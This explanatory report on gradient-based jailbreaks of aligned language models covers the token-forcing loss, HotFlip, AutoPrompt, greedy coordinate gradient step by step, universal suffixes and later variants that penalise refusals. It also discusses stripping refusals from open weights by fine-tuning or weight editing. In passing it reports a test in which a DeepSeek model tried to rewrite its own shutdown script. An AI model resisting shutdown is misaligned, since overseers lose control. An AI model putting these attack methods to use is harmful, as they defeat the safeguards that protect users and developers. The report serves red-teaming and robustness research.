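# Gradient-based jailbreak attacks on aligned language models and the defences against them

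## What a gradient-based jailbreak is and who can run one

A gradient-based jailbreak is an input, found by computing derivatives through a language model, that makes the model answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. The best-known kind is an adversarial suffix, a short string of words and punctuation that the attacker adds to the end of a request and that is usually meaningless to a human reader. People jailbroke chatbots by hand before anyone automated the process. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example in which users told ChatGPT that they were researchers who needed samples of what a model should not say. An attacker who optimises a suffix needs computing time and a copy of the model rather than the ingenuity required to write such prompts.

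### Tokens, templates and refusals

A language model works on tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of entries long. For any sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it computes a probability for each entry in the vocabulary, namely the chance that this token comes next. To produce a reply, software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole continuation of $H$ tokens is therefore a product, with one factor for each token given everything before it:

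$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

A network does arithmetic, so each token needs a numerical form. The simplest is the one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a one at the chosen token's position and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying it by a table of learned numbers picks out one row, the token's embedding, and all later layers compute on embeddings. The attacks depend on the one-hot vector because it lets an attacker differentiate the model's output with respect to the choice of token.

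After its first training on internet text, a language model can only continue text. Developers then train it on example conversations and on human comparisons between answers, a sequence that the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The model learns to refuse requests in this later stage. The literature calls the result an aligned model. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that "aligned" here means only that the model avoids harmful content, whereas "alignment" elsewhere covers human values more broadly.

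A chat template joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and any earlier turns into one long token sequence, with special marker tokens to show where each part begins. Nothing in the architecture keeps the parts separate, as Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) stress in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. The template does restrict the attacker in one way, because it adds a marker after the user's message to open the assistant's turn. The user cannot edit this marker, so a few fixed tokens separate an adversarial suffix from the reply.

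### Differentiating with respect to the input

Training a network requires a loss, a number that is low when the output is what the developer wants. The gradient of the loss is the list of its partial derivatives. In training, each derivative corresponds to one weight and gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The training software then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

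An attacker uses the same calculus but differentiates the loss with respect to the input instead of the weights, then edits the input. This produces a string of text and leaves the model unchanged.

The loss is different too. The attacker writes down a target response $y^*$, usually an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here is" plus a restatement of the request, and computes the token-forcing loss

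$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y^* \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the full input, suffix included. Suppose a target has two tokens, to which the model gives probabilities 0.1 and 0.5. The product is 0.05 and the loss about 3.0. A suffix that lifts the two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.9 brings the loss down to about 0.33. Only the opening needs a target, because, as Carlini and colleagues found, a model that has begun a reply with harmful output tends to carry on without further pushing.

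For images, following the gradient is nearly all an attacker has to do. A pixel made one per cent brighter is still a pixel, so the attacker can take many small steps and end with a valid picture. Text cannot be changed this gradually because it is made of discrete tokens. In a vocabulary of three tokens, for example, the second token is represented as (0, 1, 0). A small step might change this to (0.02, 0.97, 0.01), a blend of three tokens that nobody can type, and rounding to the nearest real token restores the original. The attacker can switch to a different token, but the gradient describes only the slope at the starting point and may wrongly predict the effect of such a large change.

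An attacker cannot try every possible suffix, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ suffixes of twenty tokens. Even for one such suffix, there are roughly 640,000 ways to change a single token, and testing each takes a separate run of the model.

### Who attacks whom, and with what access

In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break the rules its developer trained into it. In prompt injection, the user is the victim. A third party plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will read on the user's behalf, hoping that it will, say, forward the user's private mail. NIST also speaks of "direct" prompt injection when the user's own message overrides the application's instructions, but this report uses the term only for the third-party case. The optimisation is much the same for both attacks. Hofer and colleagues adapted a jailbreak algorithm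 to injection by changing the target response to a sentence in which the model agrees to carry out the planted instruction. The constraints differ more, because planted text may have to escape notice, while someone jailbreaking a chatbot can paste in any gibberish.

What an attacker can compute depends on their access to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels. With white-box access, the attacker has the architecture and weights, can observe internal states and can take gradients of any quantity. The other two levels are black-box, where the attacker sends inputs and reads outputs. At one, the service also returns token probabilities, while at the other it returns only the finished text. NIST defines white-box access more strictly, including knowledge of the training data, and calls intermediate cases "gray-box". The weights are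 enough for a gradient attack because the attacker can use them to compute every derivative the attack needs.

Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which a judge decides that the attacked model complied. The judge may be a person, a word list or another model, and the choice affects the rate. Carlini and colleagues searched the output for a chosen toxic word, so they counted as a success a reply in which the chatbot swore, explained that it was joking and politely offered to help.

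### From flipped letters to the failures of 2023

The trick that makes text searchable dates from 2017, well before chatbots had refusals to attack. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, wanted to fool a classifier that read news articles letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. They took the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the one-hot vectors of the letters. The estimated effect of replacing letter $a$ with letter $b$ at position $i$ is then a difference between two entries of that gradient:

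$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

If the gradient entry for the current letter is 0.2 and the entry for a possible replacement is 0.9, the swap should raise the loss by about 0.7. One forward and one backward pass of the network give this estimate for every letter at every position. HotFlip searches for the largest rise in loss to make the classifier wrong, while a jailbreak searches for the largest fall in the token-forcing loss. In one HotFlip example, changing the last letter of "mood" made the classifier label a world-news story as science with 95% confidence. By changing at most a tenth of the characters, HotFlip made the classifier choose the wrong topic with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of articles.

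Swapping whole words was harder, because Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to preserve the sentence's meaning. Under that rule, they could change the classifier's label on only 41 movie-review sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. A jailbreak suffix doesn't face this constraint, because it leaves the request intact and the added text doesn't have to mean anything.

Two years later, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for one short sequence that works on any input. They averaged the gradient over a batch of examples and replaced the trigger's tokens to lower the average loss. A single word placed before the second sentence of a pair made one model label 99.43% of true entailments as contradictions. They also attacked text generation, and found that a trigger optimised on the smallest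 version of OpenAI's GPT-2 worked on a larger one as well. The search for a universal trigger needs gradients, but anyone can then copy the trigger and use it on other inputs.

The next refinement, *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), used the search to find out what knowledge a model already contained rather than to attack it. The method adds a few trigger tokens to a fill-in-the-blank question, shortlists the $k$ replacements that the gradient rates most highly at one position, and then runs the model on each of the $k$ to find the best. The second step guards against the gradient's poor estimates of the effect of large changes. The resulting prompts were mostly gibberish, but with them RoBERTa classified the sentiment of film reviews with 91.4% accuracy and no change to its weights, compared with 85.2% for a sensible handwritten prompt. *AutoPrompt* therefore showed that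 gibberish can steer a language model better than plain English, three years before anyone convincingly applied the idea to refusals.

By mid-2023 researchers had tried these tools on aligned chatbots, mostly without success. Carlini and colleagues tested two optimisers, ARCA and GBDA, letting each change thirty tokens of the user's message to make the model produce a toxic word or phrase. With the tokens placed after the question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, which has no chat training, 61% on a version of LLaMA trained to chat but not aligned, and 8% on Vicuna, a LLaMA derivative with alignment training. GBDA's success rates on the same three models were 16%, 10% and 1%.

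The paper's most useful contribution is a test showing that the optimisers' failure on Vicuna was very weak evidence that alignment training had left no successful attacks to find. The researchers used brute force on GPT-2 to build test cases with known solutions. For each case, they had already found a few tokens of context that made the model emit an output to which it normally gave a probability of one in a million. They then ran the optimisers on the same cases. ARCA solved 11.1% and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens, ARCA solved only 30.6%, so the searches were missing solutions that existed. Attacks through images, by contrast, succeeded every time on aligned models that accept pictures. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text optimiser would be as successful against text-only models. Later the same year, Zou and colleagues introduced one, greedy coordinate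 gradient (GCG), a close relative of AutoPrompt.

### Open weights, and the easier way to remove refusals

Anyone who holds a model's weights can compute its gradients. For a closed model, only the developer can do this, but anyone can do it for an open-weight model, which Lambert (2026) defines in the lecture *Open Language Models* as one whose weights anyone may download and run. Open-weight models include the Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM families and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The research group Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average.

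But someone who holds the weights can also change them, which seems more direct than searching for a suffix. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its capabilities on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Their simulated adversary had technical skill and a large budget, but there are cheaper methods. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) includes one that requires no training and instead edits the weight matrices to cancel the internal direction associated with refusal. It costs less than fine-tuning and did less damage to answers on harmless questions.

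Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even by accident. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), lightweight fine-tuning on Alpaca, a harmless instruction-following dataset, weakened refusal in all 21 runs across seven chat models. Compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 points. Someone who exploits this effect deliberately can weaken refusal further. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports that safety scores on open models fell by over 60% on average.

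Someone who wants a compliant model on their own machine can get it more effectively by altering the model than by using a suffix. Resistance to suffixes, however strong, therefore cannot make an open release safe from the people who download it. Gradient-based jailbreaks matter where an attacker can send text to a model but cannot alter the copy that processes it.

One such case is another party's deployment of an open model. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes how DeepSeek offers its systems both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. An attacker can optimise a suffix on the downloaded weights and then paste it into a hosted copy of the same model, whether the host is DeepSeek or a company that built a product on the weights. The hosted copy may not behave exactly like the download, because hosts add system prompts and filters. In a test by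 Concordia AI that ChinaTechNews reports, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. That test did not involve suffixes, but it suggests how much a hosted system can differ from its bare weights. Prompt injection is a similar case, because an attacker who plants text in an email doesn't control the weights of the assistant that reads it.

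Closed models are harder to attack. The attacker optimises a suffix on an open surrogate model and hopes that it transfers. Some suffixes transferred to commercial chatbots in 2023, but Hofer and colleagues found in 2026 that injections optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

Defenders can still use gradient attacks for testing. A developer who wants to know the worst that any input can do has good reason to use the gradients, even if no outsider will ever have them, and NIST gives this as the main reason for studying white-box attacks. A successful attack proves that a bad input exists, but a failed one doesn't prove that the model is robust, because the search may have missed. The puzzles of 2023 exposed this problem, and Nasr and colleagues still call gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend methods that search over text directly.

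## Greedy coordinate gradient, step by step

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) repeatedly improves a suffix by changing one token at a time. Zou and colleagues built it from techniques already used in HotFlip and AutoPrompt. At each step, the search uses a gradient to guess which swaps are worth trying, then runs the model to measure how good those swaps are. "Coordinate" refers to the single position that changes at each step, and "greedy" means that the search takes the best swap it has found without planning ahead.

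### What the search minimises

The attacker fixes the request, the chat template and the target response $y^*$, and leaves only the suffix free. If $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of suffix positions and $V$ the size of the vocabulary, the problem is to find the suffix with the lowest token-forcing loss:

$$\min_{x_{\mathcal{I}} \in \{1,\dots,V\}^{|\mathcal{I}|}} \mathcal{L}(x), \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y^* \mid x)$$

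Computing this loss for a given suffix takes one forward pass. The attacker already has every target token, so the model can score them all at once instead of generating them one by one.

Zou and colleagues chose an affirmative opening that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is a packing list for a weekend trip", as the target. This leaves the rest of the answer to the model. A request has many acceptable answers, so an attacker who targeted a complete one would be forcing text to which the model may assign low probability, and the target would be useless for any other request. Repeating the request also rules out suffixes that change the subject. If the target were only the word "Sure", a suffix instructing the model to forget the request and tell a joke would lower the loss just as well.

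### The four steps

Each round of GCG starts from the current suffix and goes as follows.

1. Run the model forward on the whole sequence and then backward, to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector $o_i$ at each suffix position: $g_i = \nabla_{o_i}\mathcal{L}(x)$. Each $g_i$ has one entry per vocabulary token, and a single backward pass yields all of them.
2. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the most negative entries, $\mathcal{X}_i = \text{Top-}k(-g_i)$. These are the tokens for which the gradient predicts the largest fall in loss.
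3. Build a batch of $B$ candidates. Each is a copy of the current suffix with one change: pick a position at random, then a token at random from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model forward on every candidate, compute its exact loss, and adopt the candidate with the lowest.

The loop repeats for a fixed number of rounds. In the published algorithm, step 4 compares the candidates only with each other, not with the suffix they came from, so the loss can go up from one round to the next. For this reason, it makes sense to keep the best suffixes from the whole run rather than the last one. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tried the ten suffixes with the lowest loss.

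The gradient affects only the shortlist, so it doesn't have to be exact. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the backward pass with a learned predictor that estimates the gradient from the model's activations during an ordinary forward pass. A bad estimate produces a worse shortlist, but the search still chooses among the candidates by their true loss.

### Why the gradient needs checking

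The gradient with respect to a one-hot vector is really a gradient with respect to embeddings. Write $w_v$ for the embedding of token $v$, and $\nabla$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at the position in question. By the chain rule, the entry for token $v$ is the dot product $\nabla \cdot w_v$. If the current token is $a$, the loss after swapping in $v$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{a \to v}) = \mathcal{L}(x) + \nabla \cdot (w_v - w_a) + o(\lVert w_v - w_a \rVert)$$

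GCG ranks tokens by the middle term and ignores the last. This gives a first-order prediction, which assumes the loss keeps the slope it has at the current token. The ignored remainder is small when the new token's embedding is close to the current one, but it can be larger than the prediction itself when the embedding is far away.

An example small enough to work by hand shows this. Suppose the suffix has one position, embeddings have two coordinates $(e_1, e_2)$, and the loss is $(e_1 - 1)^2 + (e_2 - 0.5)^2$. The current token is A, where the loss is 1.25 and the gradient is $(-2, -1)$.

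| Token | Embedding | Predicted change | Exact loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| B | (1, 0) | −2 | 0.25 | −1.00 |
| C | (0, 1.5) | −1.5 | 2.00 | +0.75 |
| D | (2, 2) | −6 | 3.25 | +2.00 |

According to the gradient, all three swaps should lower the loss, and D should lower it most. Only B actually lowers it, and D gives the highest loss of the three. The predicted loss for D is −4.75, which is impossible because a sum of squares cannot be negative. For this loss, the error of each prediction is exactly the squared distance from A, which is 1 for B, 2.25 for C and 8 for D.

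An attacker who relied only on the gradient, as HotFlip does for a single greedy flip, would switch to D and nearly triple the loss. With $k = 2$, the attacker shortlists D and B, computes the exact loss for each, and picks B.

*TAO-Attack* (2026) traces such mistakes to the dot product, which combines how closely a swap points downhill with how far it moves. In the toy case, distance alone causes the mistake. The step to D is about 18 degrees off the steepest downhill direction and the step to B about 27, so D is slightly better aligned. But the step to D is nearly three times as long and overshoots the minimum at (1, 0.5).

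### How much the gradient contributes

Real embeddings have thousands of coordinates, and the real loss is not a simple bowl-shaped function. Li and colleagues took tokens from GCG's shortlists and compared their predicted ranking with their ranking by actual change in loss. Over 640 samples, the concordance coefficient was 0.044, where 1 means perfect agreement and around 0 means none.

That comparison covers only tokens that the gradient had already placed near the top. A ranking can order its top few hundred entries poorly and still separate them reasonably well from the tens of thousands below. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, studied this wider question outside jailbreaking, using GCG to search for text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. When they drew replacement tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, the swaps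 that helped tended to have favourable gradients. Within GCG's shortlist, helpful swaps turned up almost equally often at every rank, but the biggest gains were concentrated near the top. The gradient also ranked some useful tokens too low, mostly punctuation and formatting marks.

Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient shortlist with random tokens and kept the rest of the attack the same, including the exact test. In prompt injections against the open model Qwen3-4B, the attack succeeded about 33% of the time with random proposals and about 25% with gradient-guided ones. The result covers only one small model and two sets of agent tasks, so it doesn't settle whether gradients help against refusals, but it suggests that the exact test accounts for a good part of GCG's success. That test needs only the probability of the target response, which an attacker can sometimes get without access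 to the model's weights.

### What a run costs

In 2023 Zou and colleagues used suffixes of 20 tokens, $k = 256$, batches of 512 and 500 steps. One run therefore required $512 \times 500 = 256{,}000$ candidate evaluations but only 500 backward passes, so nearly all the computing time went into the exact test.

With a 32,000-token vocabulary, a 20-token suffix has 640,000 possible single-token swaps at each step. GCG uses the gradient to shortlist 256 swaps per position, or $20 \times 256 = 5{,}120$ in total, then tests 512 of them chosen at random, less than a thousandth of the original number. Testing every swap would take 320 million evaluations over 500 steps. GCG therefore approximates an exhaustive search with far less computation, but it can easily miss the best swap at any step.

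Li and colleagues needed 49 minutes per request to attack Llama-2-7B with batches of 512. Reducing the batch size to 64 cut the time to 7 minutes but lowered the success rate from 65.5% to 58.2%. That trade-off favours an attacker with many requests to get through, and it suggests that much of the original computation was unnecessary. About 6% of the suffixes GCG evaluated were repeats from earlier in the run, because the algorithm does not record which suffixes it has tried.

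Attacks on agents take more compute, presumably because each input also includes tool descriptions and retrieved documents. Hofer and colleagues report that a run of 800 steps with batches of 256 takes about an hour and a half on an H200 data-centre chip.

### The one change from AutoPrompt

AutoPrompt, by Shin and colleagues, works much like GCG, but it first chooses one position and considers replacements only there. GCG shortlists tokens at every position and draws its batch from all of them, so it can compare swaps at different positions in the same step.

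Zou and colleagues call this a "seemingly minor change", and it leaves the number of forward passes per step the same. But with $k = 256$, AutoPrompt chooses from 256 swaps at each step, while GCG chooses from 5,120. If AutoPrompt picks a position whose current token is already about as good as any other, it uses the whole batch to test swaps that barely help. GCG uses only about a twentieth of its batch on that position.

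The 2023 comparison isolates this choice fairly well, since both methods ran with the same batch size, shortlist length, suffix length and number of steps. Zou and colleagues thought the same change might help ARCA, an optimiser that had done poorly against Vicuna earlier that year, but they left that combination for others to try. ARCA refines the gradient estimate by taking it at several possible tokens instead of only the current one.

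### One suffix for many requests

The procedure so far yields a suffix for one request. To get a universal suffix, the attacker takes $m$ requests, each with its own affirmative target and therefore its own loss $\mathcal{L}_j$, and optimises one suffix $p$ against all of them. The shortlist at position $i$ now comes from summed gradients:

$$\mathcal{X}_i = \text{Top-}k\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^{m_c} \nabla_{o_i}\mathcal{L}_j(x^{(j)} \,\Vert\, p)\Big)$$

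Here $x^{(j)} \Vert p$ is the $j$th request followed by the suffix, and $m_c$ is the number of requests currently in use. The software clips each gradient to unit length before adding them, so that a request with a very steep loss can't dominate the sum. The exact test also adds up the losses across requests, and keeps the candidate with the lowest total. Suppose two requests each have a loss of 1.0. A swap that takes both to 0.9, for a total of 1.8, is better than one that takes them to 0.2 and 2.5, for a total of 2.7.

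The search begins with one request ($m_c = 1$) and adds the next only once the suffix works on all the current ones. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than optimising for all the requests from the beginning. They don't explain why, but a suffix that already works on a few requests is plausibly a better starting point than the initial row of exclamation marks.

The same sum can run over several models. If they share a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), their gradients have one entry for each of the same tokens, so they can be added. Zou and colleagues did this with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna to make suffixes that they tried on commercial chatbots.

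A universal suffix takes longer to optimise because every candidate has to be tested on every request currently included in the optimisation. In Hofer and colleagues' injection experiments, a universal run over 18 training cases took 21.9 hours, about fourteen times as long as a run on a single case. However, the attacker only has to run the optimisation once and can then paste the suffix after as many requests as they like.

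### White-box results in 2023

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, using AdvBench, a set of harmful strings and requests they compiled for the purpose. They compared it with AutoPrompt and with GBDA and PEZ, two methods that optimise continuous values in place of discrete tokens.

The test has three parts. In the first, the attacker controls the whole user message and must make the model output an exact harmful string. These strings average 16 tokens. In the second, the attacker optimises a suffix for one harmful request, and any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success. In the third, the attacker optimises a single universal suffix on 25 requests and tests it on 100 new ones. The figures are success rates in per cent.

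| Model | Method | Exact string | One request | 25 training requests | 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| | PEZ | 0 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| | AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| | GCG | 88 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | PEZ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| | GCG | 57 | 56 | 88 | 84 |

GBDA and PEZ rarely succeeded, even with sixteen random starts per target and only the best result counted. AutoPrompt was nearly as good as GCG at getting Vicuna to comply, but GCG did much better on harder problems. It made Llama-2 produce an exact string nineteen times as often as AutoPrompt did, and its universal suffix worked on 84% of new requests, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt's.

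On Llama-2, suffixes optimised for a single request succeeded 56% of the time, yet one universal suffix succeeded on 84% of requests that weren't used to optimise it. The 84% comes from only one suffix, so luck may have played a part. Still, if one twenty-token suffix works on most requests, many of the failed single-request searches probably missed a suffix that would have worked, rather than failing because the model was robust. Carlini and colleagues had already shown that earlier optimisers missed solutions on test problems with known answers.

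The models in these results are now old, but plain GCG still works on newer open models of similar size. Li and colleagues ran it with batches of 64 on five models released between July 2023 and February 2026. Success ranged from 47.7% on Qwen3-4B to 80.6% on Gemma-3-4B, and was 77.9% on Qwen3.5-4B, the newest. Their success rate averages graded harmfulness scores from two judge models and takes the best of ten suffixes, so it is not comparable with the table above. It shows no obvious trend with release date.

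### Stalling in local minima

A search that changes one token at a time can get stuck at a local minimum, a suffix that no single swap improves even though better suffixes exist. Suppose the current loss is 1.0 and swapping in three particular tokens would lower it to 0.2, but swapping in any one of them raises it to 1.4 and any two raise it to 1.8. To reach the better suffix by swapping in these tokens one at a time, the search would have to accept two swaps that raise the loss before the third lowers it.

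GCG might take the first step, since it adopts the best candidate in its batch even when that candidate is worse than the current suffix. But from a loss of 1.4 it can either go on to 1.8 or return to 1.0, and it will return if the earlier suffix is in the batch. One would expect a search that sometimes backtracks like this to produce the repeated evaluations that Li and colleagues counted.

The loss can stall before the search reaches a true local minimum. Each step tests only 512 of 640,000 possible swaps, so there may well be an improving swap that the gradient ranked too low or the random draw left out. The loss curve would look just as flat at a true local minimum.

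Cardoso and colleagues measured how much GCG's results depend on chance by running it several times from identical starting prompts on their feature-activation task. The results often differed considerably, with a median gap of 0.20 between the best and worst runs, on a scale where 1 is the activation of the strongest example in a reference dataset. Starting from text the model had written beat starting from random tokens in only 62% of cases.

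One remedy is to make the search less greedy. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to get over hills like the one above. On Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, the success rate rose from 68.7% to 73.6% when they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. When GPT-4o judged whether the replies were actually harmful, any improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Adding more randomness made the attack worse by both measures.

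The cruder remedy is to restart with a different random seed. In the Qwen3-4B experiment that compared gradients with random proposals, gradient-guided GCG had an average success rate of about 25%, but at least one of four independent attempts succeeded on about half the tasks. Anyone using GCG to test a model should plan for restarts, because one flat loss curve is very weak evidence about the model.

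### Suffixes that change when typed

The second failure comes from tokenization rather than the loss. GCG searches over token sequences, but an attacker normally has to send text, which the service then tokenizes again. The resulting tokens may differ from the ones the search found.

If a vocabulary contains "un", "lock" and "unlock", the search may settle on "un" followed by "lock" as two separate tokens with a low loss. Written out, they spell "unlock", which the tokenizer turns into a single token with a different embedding. The model then receives a shorter input than the one the search optimized, and the low loss applies only to a token sequence that users can't produce by typing.

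The standard precaution is a round trip. The software decodes each candidate into text, encodes the text again, and throws the candidate away unless

$$\text{encode}(\text{decode}(x)) = x$$

According to *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), GCG keeps all the candidates in a batch if every one of them fails the check. Many implementations also ban non-ASCII characters. Hofer and colleagues did so because their injections had to survive being embedded in data files on the way to the model.

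Checking only the suffix can miss tokens that merge across its edges. If the request ends in "book" and the suffix begins with "case", the tokenizer may merge them into "bookcase". The same can happen where the suffix meets the chat template. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for running and comparing attacks, therefore encodes the entire conversation at once and checks the whole sequence. Its developers tested this stricter filter on 750,000 candidates from 3,000 GCG runs. It rejected 56.4% of them, compared with 54.7% for nanoGCG, a widely used implementation that checks only the suffix.

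The difference averages under two points, but it appeared in 94% of the runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older filter were impossible to type. In total, more than half of the candidates GCG proposed in these runs were impossible to type, so a nominal batch of 512 would leave only about 220 usable swaps unless the software kept drawing until the batch was full.

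Mistakes in handling tokens can bias a test in either direction. A tester who feeds the optimised tokens directly into the model will count successes that no user of a chat window could reproduce. One who sends the text instead will see suffixes fail for a reason unrelated to the model's training, and may credit the model with resistance it doesn't have. The second error can be large. *AdversariaLLM* corrected the handling of tokens, whitespace and the markers that end a turn, and together these fixes raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights, requests and attack.

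## Later token-search attacks: what they aim for and how they search

GCG raises the probability of one fixed opening and relies on the model to continue complying after it, which doesn't always happen. Since 2023, some researchers have changed the loss to make a low value more likely to mean an actual answer, and others have changed the search to reach a low value sooner. Most kept GCG's loop of shortlisting token swaps and then computing their exact loss.

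### Compliant openings, refusing answers

Jia, Pang and colleagues (2025) give a typical example of the failure in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*. The model writes the target word for word, "Sure, here is" followed by the restated request, then refuses in the next sentence. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* describes a case in which Google's Gemma 1.1 7B had an above 60% chance of beginning with the target, yet completed the reply harmlessly. The token-forcing loss was therefore at most about 0.5, close to its minimum of zero, so a better optimiser could have gained little.

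The loss is also a poor guide to which suffix works best. In *Don't Say No*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran GCG for 500 steps, sampled 50 suffixes every 25 steps, and measured how often each one worked. The suffix with the lowest loss was not the most successful in the final batch or over the whole run.

They attribute the problem to summing the loss over the target's tokens. Suppose a target has ten tokens. One suffix gives the first token a probability of 0.05 and each of the other nine 0.95, for a total loss of about 3.46. Another gives every token a probability of 0.7, for a total of about 3.57. GCG favours the first suffix because its loss is lower, even though the model then begins as intended only one time in twenty. The nine later tokens have high probabilities only because the loss is computed with the first token already in place.

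A fixed opening may also suit some models badly. If a model never starts its answers with "Sure, here is", the search has to find a suffix that forces this unusual opening, even though another suffix might have led the model to comply in its own words. Developers can make the attack fail much more often by training specifically against the popular openings, and a tester could easily mistake that for general robustness.

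### Longer targets

Jia and colleagues' attack, I-GCG, changes the target text by inserting a clause after "Sure" in which the model describes its own answer as harmful. Jia and colleagues also made two changes to the search, described below. They tested each change separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 50 AdvBench requests and at most 1,000 steps per request.

| Change to GCG | Success rate (%) | Average steps | Total hours |
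|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 510 | 38.3 |
| Longer target | 82 | 955 | 71.6 |
| Several swaps per step | 72 | 418 | 31.9 |
| Start from an earlier suffix | 68 | 180 | 13.5 |
| All three | 100 | 55 | 4.2 |

The longer target added the most successes but nearly doubled the number of steps, presumably because it is harder to make the model produce a longer and stranger sentence. The target's wording mattered somewhat. With the search changes, I-GCG succeeded on 92% of requests without an extra clause, on 100% with a clause promising not to refuse, and on 86% to 88% with clauses describing the answer as safe. The test used 50 requests, so the gap between 92% and 100% is only four requests.

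*TAO-Attack* reports a less favourable result for GCG with a self-incriminating target of this kind. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack succeeded only 55% of the time, after 702 steps on average. The paper suggests that such a target hinders the attack because admitting harm conflicts with an aligned model's training.

### Penalties for refusing

There are countless ways to answer a request but only a few stock ways to refuse one. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss, which lowers the probability of refusals:

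$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DSN}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{affirmative}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}$$

The refusal term covers a list of common refusal phrases and every position in the reply where one could begin. To discourage a token with probability $q$, Zhou and colleagues minimise $-\log(1-q)$ rather than $\log q$, which has no lower limit. Cutting a refusal token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers $-\log(1-q)$ by only about 0.01. The same cut would lower $\log q$ by 4.6, though the token was already very unlikely, and such gains could outweigh everything else in the loss.

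They also give early target tokens more weight, from nearly 1 for the first down to 0.5 for the last. The published formula multiplies each token's probability by its weight, but taking the logarithm turns the weight into an added constant, which doesn't change how suffixes rank. The weights have to multiply the log probabilities to have the intended effect.

With both changes, the attack clearly beat GCG on Llama-2. GCG already succeeded almost every time on Vicuna and Mistral, so there was little room for improvement. On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, the attack beat GCG on both tested models, at every value of $\alpha$ that Zhou and colleagues tried.

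TAO-Attack aims its penalty more narrowly, at refusals that follow the compliant opening:

$$\mathcal{L}_1(x) = -\log p(y^* \mid x) + \alpha \log p(r \mid x, y^*)$$

Here $r$ is a refusal that the model gave earlier to the same request with a random suffix. The attack collects three of these refusals and tries to suppress them one at a time. It uses the plain $\log p$ that Zhou and colleagues avoided, but with a weight of only 0.2.

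Once the model reproduces the target opening, the attack switches to a second loss, which penalises the continuation the model currently writes after that opening. An attacker doesn't know the text of a good answer in advance, so the search can only push the model away from the evasive answers it has seen. If the model starts refusing again for several steps in a row, the attack returns to the first loss.

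In the ablation on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a version with TAO-Attack's improved token scoring and the self-incriminating target succeeded 65% of the time. Replacing that target with the refusal penalty raised success to 100% and cut the average number of steps from 620 to 261. The second loss cut only another 18 steps. Because the target changed at the same time, the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, but the large improvement suggests that much of GCG's difficulty with Llama-2 came from the loss rather than the search. Other attacks build the loss from the model's internal activations.

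### A reward for the whole answer

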